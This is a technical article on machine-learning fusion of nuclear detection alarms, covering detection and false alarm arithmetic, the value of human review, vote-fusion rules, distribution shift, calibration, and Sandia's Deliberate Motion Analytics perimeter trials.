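# Machine-learning fusion of nuclear detection alarms without human verification

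## Alarms, detection probability and human verification

Machine-learning fusion of nuclear detection alarms uses trained software to combine the outputs of several sensors into one decision about whether to raise an alarm. Today a person usually checks that decision before anyone acts on it. Removing this check would save time and labour, but it would also remove the last chance to notice that the software is wrong. Whether removing it is worthwhile depends on how many real threats the system catches, how many harmless things set it off, and what the person's check contributes.

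"Nuclear detection" covers four different jobs. The first is catching intruders at nuclear sites. *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide, lists sensors for this job, including microwave links, infrared beams, buried cables, taut wires and vibration sensors on fences. Customs officers look for smuggled radioactive material with portal monitors, which use slabs of plastic that flash when gamma rays strike them, often alongside neutron counters. Networks that watch for nuclear explosions use seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound sensors and air samplers that collect radioactive particles and gases. Missile warning relies on satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and on radars that track what the rocket released.

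### Scores, thresholds and unwanted alarms

In all four jobs, the equipment reduces its measurements to a score and declares an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Detection probability is the chance that a real threat triggers an alarm, before any person reviews it. False alarm probability is the chance that a harmless case, such as a truck carrying nothing illicit, triggers one. The threshold determines both probabilities, so lowering it catches weaker threats but also causes more false alarms. *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off for intrusion sensors, where a more sensitive setting makes intruders easier to detect but also lets wind, rain and temperature changes set off more alarms.

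There are two kinds of unwanted alarm. A false alarm has no identifiable outside cause and may come from electronic noise or a statistical fluctuation. A nuisance alarm occurs when a working sensor responds to something real but harmless, such as an animal at the fence or a driver who has just had a medical scan with a radioactive tracer. The difference matters when officers measure a vehicle again, because the driver who had the scan will still be radioactive. A statistical fluctuation at a portal monitor is unlikely to recur, as Geelhood, Ely and colleagues (2003) point out in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*.

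The term "false alarm" is used loosely. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017) treats false alarms as the subset of nuisance alarms that the equipment itself generates, but "false alarm probability" normally counts other nuisance alarms too.

Aragon and colleagues note that security staff also call alarms with "no identifiable cause" "unknown", because an intruder trying to get past the sensor could be causing them. Someone assigns the label after looking for a cause and failing to find one. A system that nobody reviews produces only alarms, and it cannot sort them into false, nuisance and real unless the software has some other source of evidence.

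### Two meanings of "detection"

Two US agencies use the word "detection" for different things. In the Department of Energy's vocabulary, an alarm that nobody assesses does not count. ("Assessment" is the plant-security term for human verification; at borders the term is "adjudication".) Aragon and colleagues write the department's probability of detection as a product:

P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(transmission) × P(assessment)

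Detection requires the sensor to react to the intruder, the alarm to reach the people who watch for it, and those people to judge its cause correctly. However good the sensor is, detection has not occurred if a cut cable stops the alarm or the guard ignores it.

The NRC, which regulates commercial nuclear plants, uses "detection" for what the department calls sensing, and treats assessment separately. *Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026), a set of slides on a program that fuses perimeter sensors, explains this difference. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, also lists "detect" and "assess" separately among the capabilities a plant must maintain.

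The same percentage can therefore describe two quite different systems. Suppose a perimeter has 90% detection in the NRC's sense, every alarm reaches the guards, and they judge 95% of real alarms correctly. Its detection probability in the department's sense is then 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For the perimeter to reach 90% in that sense, its sensors would have to detect almost 95% of real threats. The NRC's figure corresponds to plain detection probability, and the department's to confirmed detection probability, which is the chance that a real threat makes the system declare an alarm and that the reviewer accepts it as real.

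But readers cannot tell from the agency's name on the cover which meaning of "detection" a report uses. Bowen and colleagues write that "Detection without assessment is not considered detection" in a report that the NRC itself published. In a training exercise from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, sensing and assessment have separate scores, and "detection" refers to sensing. Anyone comparing two detection probabilities has to check whether each one includes assessment.

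The familiar "90% detection at 95% confidence" is a lower bound. If a tester crosses a sensor's zone 30 times and the sensor alarms every time, the true detection probability could still be as low as about 0.905, because a sensor with that probability would pass all 30 trials one time in twenty. A single miss in 30 lowers the bound to 0.85. In its training notes, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) explains that the 90% mostly means nobody has run enough tests to show anything better, and warns that a detection figure is useless without a good description of the test conditions. A sensor that detects a walking adult in dry weather may do worse with someone crawling in the rain.

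### The base-rate problem

Because real threats are extremely rare, most alarms are false. If one vehicle in a million carries illicit nuclear material and the false alarm probability is 0.001, a monitor that screens a million vehicles will raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. An officer who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of a real threat at about one in a thousand.

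The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With D for detection probability, F for false alarm probability and b for the share of cases that are real threats (the base rate):

P(threat, given an alarm) = D × b / (D × b + F × (1 − b))

When b is one in a million, raising D from 0.90 to 0.99 hardly changes the probability that an alarm is real, which depends almost entirely on F. For an alarm to be as likely real as not, F would also have to fall to about one in a million.

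A false alarm probability of 0.001 is a realistic assumption. Geelhood and colleagues put the chance of a purely statistical alarm below 0.1% when the threshold is three standard deviations above background (for an exact normal distribution, the one-sided probability is 0.135%). Nuisance alarms add to this, and in cargo surveys they are more frequent than statistical alarms.

Engineers state alarm rates at a plant perimeter per day because there are no separate vehicles to count. The NRC's design goal allows one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A hypothetical site with 20 zones could meet that goal and still produce 40 unwanted alarms a day, or 14,600 a year.

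### Four places for the person

"A human in the loop" can mean several things, and they fail differently.

In the oldest arrangement, a person reviews every alarm and nothing happens until they accept it, so an absent or overwhelmed reviewer causes missed threats. Confirmed detection probability is the detection probability multiplied by the share of real alarms that the reviewer accepts.

A second arrangement puts software in front of the reviewer, who sees only the alarms it passes on and cannot recover those it discards. This reduces the reviewer's workload but adds another factor to the product that gives the overall detection probability. If the system alarms on 99% of threats, the filter passes 98% of those alarms and the reviewer accepts 95% of what arrives, about 92% of threats lead to a response. Unless someone regularly samples the discarded alarms, a faulty filter goes unnoticed,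 because the loss of detection produces no alarm or fault message.

Alternatively, the system may start a response by itself while a person holds a veto. If the person does not answer in time, the response goes ahead, so the risk from an absent reviewer is an unwanted response rather than a missed threat. The protection the veto gives depends on how long the person has and whether there is any evidence to consult within that time. Even in ordinary plant assessment, the NRC similarly requires guards to identify the cause of an alarm before that cause disappears from view.

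Finally, nobody reviews, and the software's decision is the system's decision.

These arrangements differ in what happens after the alarm, and an organisation can slide from one to another without changing any equipment. If operators have a veto but never have time to use it, the organisation is in practice using the fourth arrangement.

### What a reviewer is worth

An invented example shows what fusion software has to achieve before it can replace a human reviewer. A single detector has an adjustable threshold. Without review, every unwanted alarm leads to a response, so the operator has to set the threshold high. With review, the operator can lower the threshold because the reviewer handles the extra alarms. In this example, the reviewer accepts 95% of real alarms and dismisses 99% of unwanted ones.

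| | No review | Every alarm reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| False alarm probability, before review | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Threats that lead to a response | 0.90 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 |
| Harmless cases that lead to a response | 0.00001 | 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 |
| Alarms to review per million harmless cases | none | 1,000 |

Both systems respond to about ten harmless cases in a million. The reviewed system catches 94% of threats and the unreviewed one 90%.

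The four-point gain comes from the lower alarm threshold that human review permits. Review after an alarm can only remove detections. The lower threshold caught 9 more threats in every 100, and review then removed about 5. If the operator adds a reviewer but leaves the threshold unchanged, confirmed detection probability drops from 0.90 to about 0.86, and the only benefit is fewer unwanted responses.

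Fusion software that works without review must therefore exceed a detection probability of 0.94 at a false alarm probability of 0.00001. Exceeding 0.90 would show only that it is better than the old detector alone.

Suppose that the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that threats produce the same curve shifted upwards by 5.55. A threshold of 4.26 then gives the unreviewed figures in the table, and a threshold of 3.09 gives the reviewed ones, to within rounding. On this model the reviewer looks quite replaceable, because increasing the shift by only 5%, to about 5.82, would give a detection probability of 0.94 without review.

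The model's results are too optimistic because real unwanted alarms do not fall off the way a bell curve does. In the portal data that Geelhood and colleagues discuss, slightly radioactive cargo, medical patients and legal shipments dominate the false alarm curve. A truckload of such cargo produces a reading far above background every time it passes, and a less noisy detector will only measure it more precisely. To eliminate those alarms, the software needs evidence that distinguishes the cargo from a threat, such as the energies of the gamma rays.

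A human reviewer often adds information that the first alarm did not contain. For example, a guard looks at a camera image, and a border officer measures the vehicle again. According to the NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, the guards' check also tells the security force how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they carry. Fusion software that receives only the original sensor signals has to make up for the missing image as well as the missing judgement.

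The reviewer's 95% and 99% deserve the same suspicion because they are not constants. Sandia National Laboratories warns of a "cry wolf" effect, in which nuisance alarms weaken the response to real ones. Aragon and colleagues write that detection goes to zero past some critical rate of unwanted alarms. In the example, the lower threshold gives the reviewer a hundred times as many unwanted alarms as the higher one would. A small drop in the reviewer's performance would also be enough to make the reviewed system catch fewer threats than the unreviewed one. This happens if the reviewer accepts fewer than 91% of real alarms (0.90 divided by 0.99).

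Operators rarely meet a real threat, so any figure for their acceptance rate has to come from drills. The Department of Energy standard *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016) treats the operator as part of the detection system and scores operators on tests, workload and the time they take to acknowledge an alarm. It also warns that constant test alarms can make operators complacent.

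Proving that software meets the required detection and false alarm probabilities is difficult. To show a detection probability of at least 0.94 with 95% confidence, testers need 49 trials without a miss, which is feasible for a fence but harder for rarer kinds of threat. A low false alarm probability is even harder to prove. Geelhood and colleagues consider about 30,000 vehicles enough to chart a portal monitor's false alarm curve, but at a false alarm probability of 0.00001, that many vehicles would produce only 0.3 false alarms on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the software stays below that probability would take roughly 300,000 harmless passages without an alarm.

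## How several alarms are fused into one decision

A fence sensor, a radar and a heat camera covering the same ground produce three streams of measurements. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages at which such streams can be combined. In data fusion, the sensors send all their raw measurements to a central computer, which analyses them together. In feature fusion, each sensor first reduces its measurements to a few informative numbers, such as the gamma-ray count in one energy band, and the computer combines those. In decision fusion, each sensor applies its own threshold and sends only a yes or a no, which engineers call its vote.

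Fusing raw data keeps the most information but needs the fastest network. *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements* (Rao, Greulich and colleagues, 2020) describes sensors that monitored a research reactor's cooling system from outside. Current clamps on the power lines took 200,000 measurements a second, infrasound sensors took 200, and heat cameras took one small image every three seconds. At 16 bits per measurement, one clamp channel would produce 3.2 megabits a second, whereas a vote takes one bit. The researchers fused features, such as the activity of the cooling fans, to estimate the reactor's power. The error was 16.5% with the clamps alone, 5.1% with infrared temperature differences alone and about 3.5% with the full combination.

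A sensor can also send its score, or its score rounded to a few bits. Abdelkader and colleagues write that scores improve detection most when signals are weak, but that sending them uses more bandwidth and transmission power.

The layout of the network also affects reliability and speed. A single fusion centre receives all the evidence, but it needs a reliable link to every sensor, and the whole system fails if the centre does. Local hubs that combine nearby sensors reduce the traffic, but an error at a hub carries through to the final decision. Sensors can also exchange messages with their neighbours until their results agree, which removes the need for a centre but takes longer.

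### Counting votes

Suppose each sensor has a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm probability of 0.01. If the sensors err independently, these probabilities multiply across sensors.

| Rule for declaring an alarm | Detection probability | False alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Both of two sensors | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 |
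| Two of three sensors | 0.99275 | 0.000298 |

The last row adds up the ways to get at least two votes. For detection, that is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³. In general, if each of n sensors votes yes with probability p, then:

P(at least k yes votes) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i sensors out of n. Setting p to 0.95 gives the detection probability, and setting it to 0.01 gives the false alarm probability.

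Fusing the votes of two sensors improves either the detection probability or the false alarm probability but worsens the other, while fusing three improves both. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove that the votes of two identical sensors cannot give a higher detection probability than one sensor at the same false alarm probability. Suppose each sensor has a false alarm probability of 0.01 and a detection probability of 0.95, and the fusion centre declares an alarm when both vote yes and tosses a coin when they disagree. The fused false alarm probability is 0.0001 plus half of 0.0198, or 0.01, and the fused detection probability is 0.9025 plus half of 0.095, or 0.95, the same as for one sensor.

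This result assumes that the sensors' thresholds stay the same. If their scores follow the bell curves of the earlier reviewer example, the designer can lower both thresholds until each sensor has a false alarm probability of 0.1 and a detection probability of about 0.996. If both must alarm, the pair has a false alarm probability of 0.01 and a detection probability of about 0.993, compared with 0.95 for one sensor. Like the human reviewer in that example, the second sensor makes it practical to use a lower threshold.

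A vote also discards how far the reading was above or below the threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculate the effect for four sensors, each with a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm probability of 0.05. Requiring two votes of four gives a detection probability of 0.9995 and a false alarm probability of 0.014. Adding up the four raw readings instead gives 0.9998 and 0.001, a fourteenfold reduction in false alarms.

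### Weighing votes

Counting treats all sensors alike, which wastes information if some are better than others. A better rule comes from an argument by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Suppose the operator will tolerate a certain false alarm probability and no more. The designer has to choose which readings will trigger an alarm. Putting a reading x on that list raises the detection probability by P(x | threat), the chance of seeing x when a threat is present, and uses up P(x | no threat) of the false alarm allowance. The best value comes from readings with a large likelihood ratio:

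L(x) = P(x | threat) / P(x | no threat)

The designer should therefore add readings in descending order of L until the allowance runs out, which means declaring an alarm whenever L exceeds a threshold t. Any other rule with the same false alarm probability must swap readings with L above t for readings with L below t, so it detects fewer threats.

The Neyman-Pearson rule does not require an estimate of how common threats are. An operator who has one can use it to set t, along with the costs of the two kinds of error:

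t = ((1 − b) / b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed threat)

If one case in a million is a threat (b = 10⁻⁶) and missing a threat is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is about 100. A yes vote from one of the sensors above has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.01, or 95, which is just below the threshold.

When sensors are independent, the likelihood ratio for a set of votes is the product of the ratios for each vote, so its logarithm is a sum. Z. Chair and P. R. Varshney derived the resulting rule in 1986. A yes vote from a sensor with detection probability D and false alarm probability F adds ln(D/F) to the total, and a no vote adds ln((1 − D)/(1 − F)), which is negative for any useful sensor. For the sensors above, a yes adds 4.55 and a no subtracts 2.99. If all sensors are identical, the rule reduces to counting votes.

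The weights matter when the sensors differ. Suppose one good sensor has the usual detection probability of 0.95 and false alarm probability of 0.01, while two poor ones each have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10. A majority vote gives a detection probability of 0.889 and a false alarm probability of 0.0118, both worse than the good sensor alone. Under the Chair-Varshney rule, the likelihood ratio is about 10.6 when only the good sensor raises an alarm and about 2.5 when only the two poor sensors do. A threshold between those values makes the system follow the good sensor. Lowering the threshold to just below the smaller ratio also lets the two poor sensors trigger an alarm together, which raises the detection probability to 0.9745 and the false alarm probability to 0.0199.

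The probabilities have to describe the votes the centre receives, which may differ from those the sensors sent. Abdelkader and colleagues show how to correct for a link that flips some votes at random. If it flips 1% of them, the chance of receiving a yes falls from 0.95 to 0.941 when a threat is present and rises from 0.01 to 0.0198 when none is. This roughly halves the likelihood ratio of a yes, from 95 to about 48. The correction does not cover votes that someone has falsified. If a vote does not arrive, the centre has to adjust its threshold to the number of votes it has.

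### When sensors err together

Three yes votes from the independent sensors have a combined likelihood ratio of 95³, or about 857,000. If one case in a million is a threat, the chance that the alarm is real is 46%, though this figure depends heavily on the sensors being independent.

Suppose that rain triggers two sensors at once with probability 0.001. If the system raises an alarm only when both sensors agree, its false alarm probability becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times the figure for independent sensors. Each sensor's own false alarm probability rises only from 0.01 to about 0.011, so testing the sensors separately would do little to reveal the problem.

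Adding sensors does not help if the rain triggers them too. When three sensors must all agree, the probability of a false alarm is one in a million if they are independent, but about one in a thousand if the rain can trigger all three. This lowers the likelihood ratio of three yes votes from 857,000 to about 857, and the chance that the alarm is real from 46% to less than one in a thousand. A fusion centre that still used the Chair-Varshney weights would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 1,000.

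Sensors can also miss threats together. If fog hides 2% of intruders from all three sensors, the two-of-three rule detects 0.98 × 0.99275, or about 97.3%, of all intruders. Adding sensors with the same weakness cannot raise detection above 98%.

Radiation counters can also err together because a source at an unknown place raises the counts of all the counters near it and leaves the distant ones almost unchanged. Their readings are therefore correlated even if their electronics have nothing in common. Whipps, Ertin and Moses include this correlation in their statistical model of a counter network. Voting over time has a similar weakness, because consecutive decisions can share the same background radiation. Sen, Rao and colleagues (2020) use this kind of voting in *Detecting Low-level Radiation Sources Using Border Monitoring Gamma Sensors*, taking a majority of the decisions within a time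 window.

The designer can choose sensors that respond to different harmless causes, or account for the correlation in the fusion rule. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair-Varshney rule in this way, but the extended rule needs correlation coefficients for every pair, triple and larger group of sensors. Three sensors have 4 such coefficients and ten sensors have 1,013, and each must be estimated separately for threats and for harmless cases. A handful of tests doesn't provide enough data to estimate that many.

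A copula, a formula that joins the separate distributions of several sensors into one, needs far fewer numbers. *Distributed detection of a nuclear radioactive source using fusion of correlated decisions* (2007) applies one to a small group of radiation counters and reports better detection than with the Chair-Varshney rule. According to *Copula-based fusion of correlated decisions*, the designer needs to know only how each sensor behaves by itself. But the designer still has to choose the copula, which means assuming how the sensors' errors are related.

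### What machine learning replaces

All these rules require someone to supply the weights or the distributions behind them, whereas machine learning estimates them from examples. *Simple algorithm for adaptive decision fusion* describes an early version of this approach for a fusion centre whose sensors are of unknown reliability. The centre starts with a weighted sum of votes and adjusts the weights using examples with known answers. The weights learned by logistic regression, a standard method of this kind, would approach the Chair-Varshney weights if the sensors were independent and the examples plentiful.

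Larger models, such as a neural network or a collection of decision trees, can also replace the assumed distributions. They can take scores and features as inputs, including the path of a moving object, and learn how they interact. Such a model could learn that two fence alarms are weaker evidence of an intruder when a rain gauge reads high. This would correct for the common cause in the earlier example without anyone specifying a correlation coefficient, but only if the training data include rainy nights, some of them with intruders.

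Abdelkader and colleagues caution that learned fusion still depends on assumptions about its training data and the conditions of use. Training usually reduces the average error over the examples, but a small average error does not guarantee any particular false alarm probability, so someone has to set the final threshold using separate data.

### Oak Ridge's test on weak uranium sources

*On Feature, Classifier and Detector Fusers for 235U Signatures* (Rao, Hooper and Ladd-Lively, 2022) reports a test of learned fusion on real measurements. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used data from 21 sodium iodide detectors arranged around a small uranium-235 source (191 microcuries) at distances of 0.75 to 5.78 metres. Runs with the source lasted 120 seconds, and runs without it lasted 60. For each second, they counted the gamma rays in two energy bands where uranium-235 emits,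 123–160 and 166–203 kiloelectronvolts.

Eight trained classifiers sorted measurements into "source" and "no source". They included decision trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes. Six other programs, called fusers, took the classifiers' votes as inputs. The smaller of two experiments used 240 one-second counts from two background runs and one source run. The larger used 480 counts for training and ten other runs for testing, four of them with the source.

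The fusers had lower training error than the single classifiers at every distance. On test data, they still had lower error for the inner and middle detectors. For the seven outer detectors, which were more than 3.5 metres from the source, they did worse than two of the single classifiers, a support vector machine and a program that chooses among several methods automatically. The fusers had overfitted, meaning they had learned accidental patterns in the training data. Using both energy bands widened the gap between training and test error, and more training data narrowed it.

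Combining detectors worked better than combining classifiers. Adding detectors helped most in the outer group, where the signal was weakest, and least in the inner group, where single detectors already made few errors. In the middle group, the second detector visibly improved results and later ones added little. The researchers attribute the advantage of combining detectors to physics, since more detectors catch more gamma rays. Running eight classifiers on the same counts does not increase the number caught.

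The study also contains a theorem about how much fusion improves on the best single classifier. As the number of training examples grows, the gain estimated from the data is increasingly likely to be close to the best achievable gain. That best gain could be negative unless the fuser can copy any one of its inputs, and so do at least as well as the best of them. Rao and colleagues call this ability the isolation property.

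The guarantee assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and it covers new data only if they come from the same distribution. The counts in the experiment came from one room, with a stationary source in a fixed position, so even a perfect result there would not extend to a different background. According to the paper, the theorem is also too coarse for small samples. Its confidence level is 100% minus the failure probabilities for the fuser and each classifier. If each probability were 1%, the confidence level for eight classifiers would be 91%.

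Later Oak Ridge experiments had more problems of this kind. In *Classification Analytics of 239Pu and 235U Source Signatures Using Gamma Spectral Regions*, Rao, Abrecht and colleagues (2023) again report significant overfitting, now for plutonium as well. They also report that some detectors underperformed although the manufacturer had made them all alike, and that the pattern differed between the two materials. A fusion rule that gives nominally identical sensors equal weight would be wrong there. In *Selection of Training Sets for 235U Source Detection Classifiers Using Gamma Signatures*, Rao, Redding and colleagues (2023) studied which detectors provide the best training data for finding a source at an unknown distance. The farther detectors in the middle group gave the lowest test error, although the nearest detectors had the clearest signals.

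Fusion did much better in another Oak Ridge project, which used gases from a processing plant's exhaust stack to recognise when workers were dissolving irradiated neptunium targets. *Classification and Fusion of Two Disparate Data Streams and Nuclear Dissolutions Application* (Rao, Ma and He, 2022) reports that detection rose from 70% at a 20% false alarm rate to 95% at 5%, and attributes the gain to fusion together with switching between 6-hour and 24-hour measurements. The abstract of the earlier study it cites for this result, *Classification of Dissolution Events Using Fusion of Effluents Measurements and Classifiers* (2020), reports 98% detection and a false alarm rate under 2% "for this data set". A 5% rate means about one false alarm every five days when the system makes one decision every six hours, but it would mean hundreds a day at a border crossing with thousands of vehicles daily.

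### Simulated threats and distribution shift

The Oak Ridge researchers could bring a uranium source into a laboratory, but operators of working systems have millions of harmless measurements and almost none of real threats. Developers therefore usually have to simulate threats or inject them by adding a calculated threat signal to a real background measurement.

*Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025) shows how this works for gamma spectra, which record how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. The method mixes the known spectra of radioactive materials in chosen proportions, then adds the random variation found in real counts. It can produce as many examples as training requires, but a detection probability measured on them applies only to simulated threats. In *Transfer Learning in Automated Gamma Spectral Identification* (2020),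 Moore, Turk and colleagues took networks trained only on modelled spectra and trained them further on measured ones.

Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, covariate shift, the measurements change but their meaning does not, as when more of the sources in the field have shielding than those in the training set. A temperature change can also cause covariate shift by altering the output of some detectors, which moves the whole spectrum up or down the energy scale.

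In prior shift, the distribution of measurements within each class stays the same, but the classes become more or less common. This happens to almost every threat detector, because developers train it on far more threats than it will ever meet. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases gives a truck a 99% probability of being a threat. The odds are 99 to 1 if half of all trucks are threats. If only one in a million is, the odds shrink by a factor of about a million, and the true probability is about 1 in 10,000.

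This arithmetic easily corrects a known prior shift. Covariate shift is harder to correct because the developer may not know what has changed. Abdelkader and colleagues describe one defence, which is to choose the rule that performs best under the worst of several plausible conditions. This sacrifices some performance in normal conditions and protects only against the conditions the designer thought to include. Retraining on recent data can also help, but the model may lose what it learned from earlier conditions.

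### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 are real. A model can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. This hardly matters for a single detector, because the operator can move the threshold, but it matters a great deal in fusion, where the scores serve as weights. Suppose a classifier reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 when the true value is 10, while two of the good sensors from the earlier examples report no threat. The correct combined ratio is about 0.03, which is evidence against a threat, but the inflated score raises it to about 2.6, which is evidence for one.

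Abdelkader and colleagues recommend checking calibration separately for different signal strengths, link qualities, groups of devices and event frequencies. This is practically impossible with real threats because, at one threat per million vehicles, collecting 100 of them would mean screening about 100 million vehicles and identifying every threat among them. Developers therefore have to use simulated or staged threats, and any flaw in the simulation carries over into the calibration check.

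A system can also abstain from a decision when the evidence is unclear. Thomopoulos and colleagues proposed a simple form of this in 1987. They give each sensor two additional thresholds, one on either side of the usual one, and call the range between them the "no confidence" region. The sensor still votes, but it also sends the fusion centre an extra bit to indicate whether the reading fell in that region. They found that fusing votes with these extra bits performs about as well as fusing the raw data.

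When the fused system abstains, the case must still go to a person, count as an alarm, or count as no alarm. If the system abstains on 1% of a million harmless vehicles, a person would have 10,000 cases to check, compared with only 1,000 from the reviewed system in the earlier example. Counting abstentions as alarms would turn those 10,000 vehicles into unwanted alarms, while counting them as no alarm would let any threat among the unclear cases pass unnoticed.

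Collecting more evidence sometimes avoids this choice. Abdelkader and colleagues describe systems in which a small model handles the easy cases and calls on more sensors or a larger model when its confidence is low. This works only if the small model's confidence is reliable, and distribution shift can make a model confident about measurements unlike its training data. The system then stops collecting evidence too early and can miss a threat that the other sensors would have detected.

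## Perimeter sensors at nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant's perimeter, fusion software can do most of the alarm sorting that guards would otherwise do by eye. Sandia National Laboratories developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) with Management Sciences, a small company in Albuquerque. DMA combines data from radar, video and other sensors and raises an alarm only when something appears to be heading for the site on purpose. Officers check camera images only for the alarms that DMA raises.

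Alarms need sorting because sensitive sensors react to almost everything. One radar produced about 100 nuisance alarms during a ten-minute light shower, according to the LWRS Program (2022), a Department of Energy programme that helps existing reactors stay in service.

The other motive is to save money. Evans, Russell and Cipiti (2022), in *New Security Concepts for Advanced Reactors*, estimate that a DMA perimeter would cost about $2.65 million to build, compared with about $4.5 million for a traditional one. The saving comes from leaving out perimeter lights, cable trenches and the inner fence, so it does not depend on removing the officer who looks at the image.

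### From radar hits to an alarm

Engineers first set each sensor's alarm threshold far lower than guards could tolerate if they saw every alarm. A later check makes this practical, as the human reviewer did in the earlier example.

*VMD fused radar*, a patent from National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, explains why radar and video motion detection (VMD) suit this approach. A traditional perimeter sensor covers a strip one to six feet wide and raises its alarm at a single point. Radar and video can cover a strip 30 to 130 feet wide and report the same person 5 to 100 times as they cross it. Those reports show speed, direction and persistence, which a single alarm cannot.

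To separate these reports, or hits, from the background, the software in the patent's design maps how strongly each patch of ground normally reflects radar, then searches for clusters of hits that the background would rarely produce by chance. If moving grass causes an average of two hits in one patch over ten seconds, and the hits are independent, the chance of eight or more in that time is about 0.0011. Software that made 100,000 such checks a day would still find about 110 clusters caused by grass, so a cluster alone cannot justify an alarm.

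DMA therefore joins hits into tracks, each representing the possible path of one object. Russell, Stern and Blemel (2022), in *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"*, name Kalman filters as one of the tools. A Kalman filter predicts where an object will be at the next scan, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

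P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the filter predicts that a walker is 20 metres from the fence, with a variance of 4, and the radar measures 18 metres, with a variance of 1, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 18.4 metres. A radar detection far from the predicted position probably comes from something other than the walker.

Sometimes a hit could belong to more than one object, for example when a person and a deer cross paths. Multi-hypothesis tracking keeps several ways of assigning hits to objects until later scans favour one. Russell and colleagues want the system to postpone unclear decisions while more information may still arrive, and to focus on the most imminent threats.

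A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, then scores each track. In the patent, the score depends on the number of points in the track, its direction and speed, and how many points came from radar alone, video alone or both together. The software updates the score with every new point. Ten independent points, each three times as likely to come from an intruder as from foliage, would give a likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But one gust can move the same branch for ten seconds, and treating the resulting points as independent would exaggerate the evidence, just as it does when rain triggers several sensors at once.

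A track shows only that something keeps moving, which could be a wet tumbleweed in the wind, to use the patent's example. DMA declares an alarm when the track also shows deliberate motion toward the protected side. The width of the strip limits how much evidence the software can collect before declaring an alarm. A person running at 10 feet per second crosses a 35-foot strip in 3.5 seconds, which gives a radar with one scan per second three or four measurements. Sandia's newer design has a 40-metre strip, which takes about 13 seconds to cross at the same speed.

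DMA treats hits from both sensors as stronger evidence, but if one sensor fails, a long enough track from the other can trigger an alarm. Radar can thus limit the loss of detection when a camera faces the sun, although the radar's hits can no longer be checked against the camera's.

It is unclear how much DMA relies on machine learning. Russell's *Deliberate Motion Analytics Fused Radar and Video Test Results* lists machine learning alongside tracking and Bayesian networks. Evans and colleagues call the approach "deterministic" and say it scores features of an intruder's motion. Russell's *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (2026) lists Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking, but not machine learning. (SMRs are small modular reactors.) If engineers set most of the rules by hand, gaps in training data matter less, but the system depends more on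 the engineers' assumptions about how intruders move.

DMA signals an alarm by closing a switch, as an ordinary microwave sensor does, so a plant can connect DMA to its existing alarm console. A camera that records both visible light and heat turns to the alarm's coordinates and follows the intruder while an officer judges the cause. *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction* (Blemel, 2024) adds live maps and alerts on responders' mobile devices.

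Verification also lets the developers check whether DMA was right. Russell and colleagues present a 15-hour record with many radar hits, in which DMA declared two alarms. Someone verified that both were people crossing the detection zone.

### Trials in the field

The longest trial ran from July to December 2015 inside a traditional two-fence perimeter. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reports that radar and video analytics (software that picks out moving objects in camera images) produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms, while DMA produced one. On one stormy day, the sensors produced about 5,000 alarms and DMA produced none. Detection of walkers, runners and crawlers exceeded the Department of Energy's requirement.

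Sandia then moved the sensors beyond the fence, to rough desert ground with native plants. Russell (2021), in *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, reports that in 28 hours radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms, video produced 143,211, and DMA produced none. DMA also detected all 140 test crossings of the zone, 35 each by walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on the belly.

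The raw counts deserve some caution. Russell attributes 95% of each sensor's alarms to weather and 5% to wildlife, to within one alarm. This suggests that the team estimated the shares instead of identifying the cause of every alarm. One camera produced about a million alarms a day and a second about 100,000. Russell suspected a bad camera or an unstable tower, and the data overloaded the team's analysis software. The published video count works out at about 123,000 a day, close to the second camera's rate, so DMA's count of zero may not cover the first. Russell thought it was too early to state a nuisance alarm rate. His 2026 slides still use the 28-hour result as their example of detection beyond the fence.

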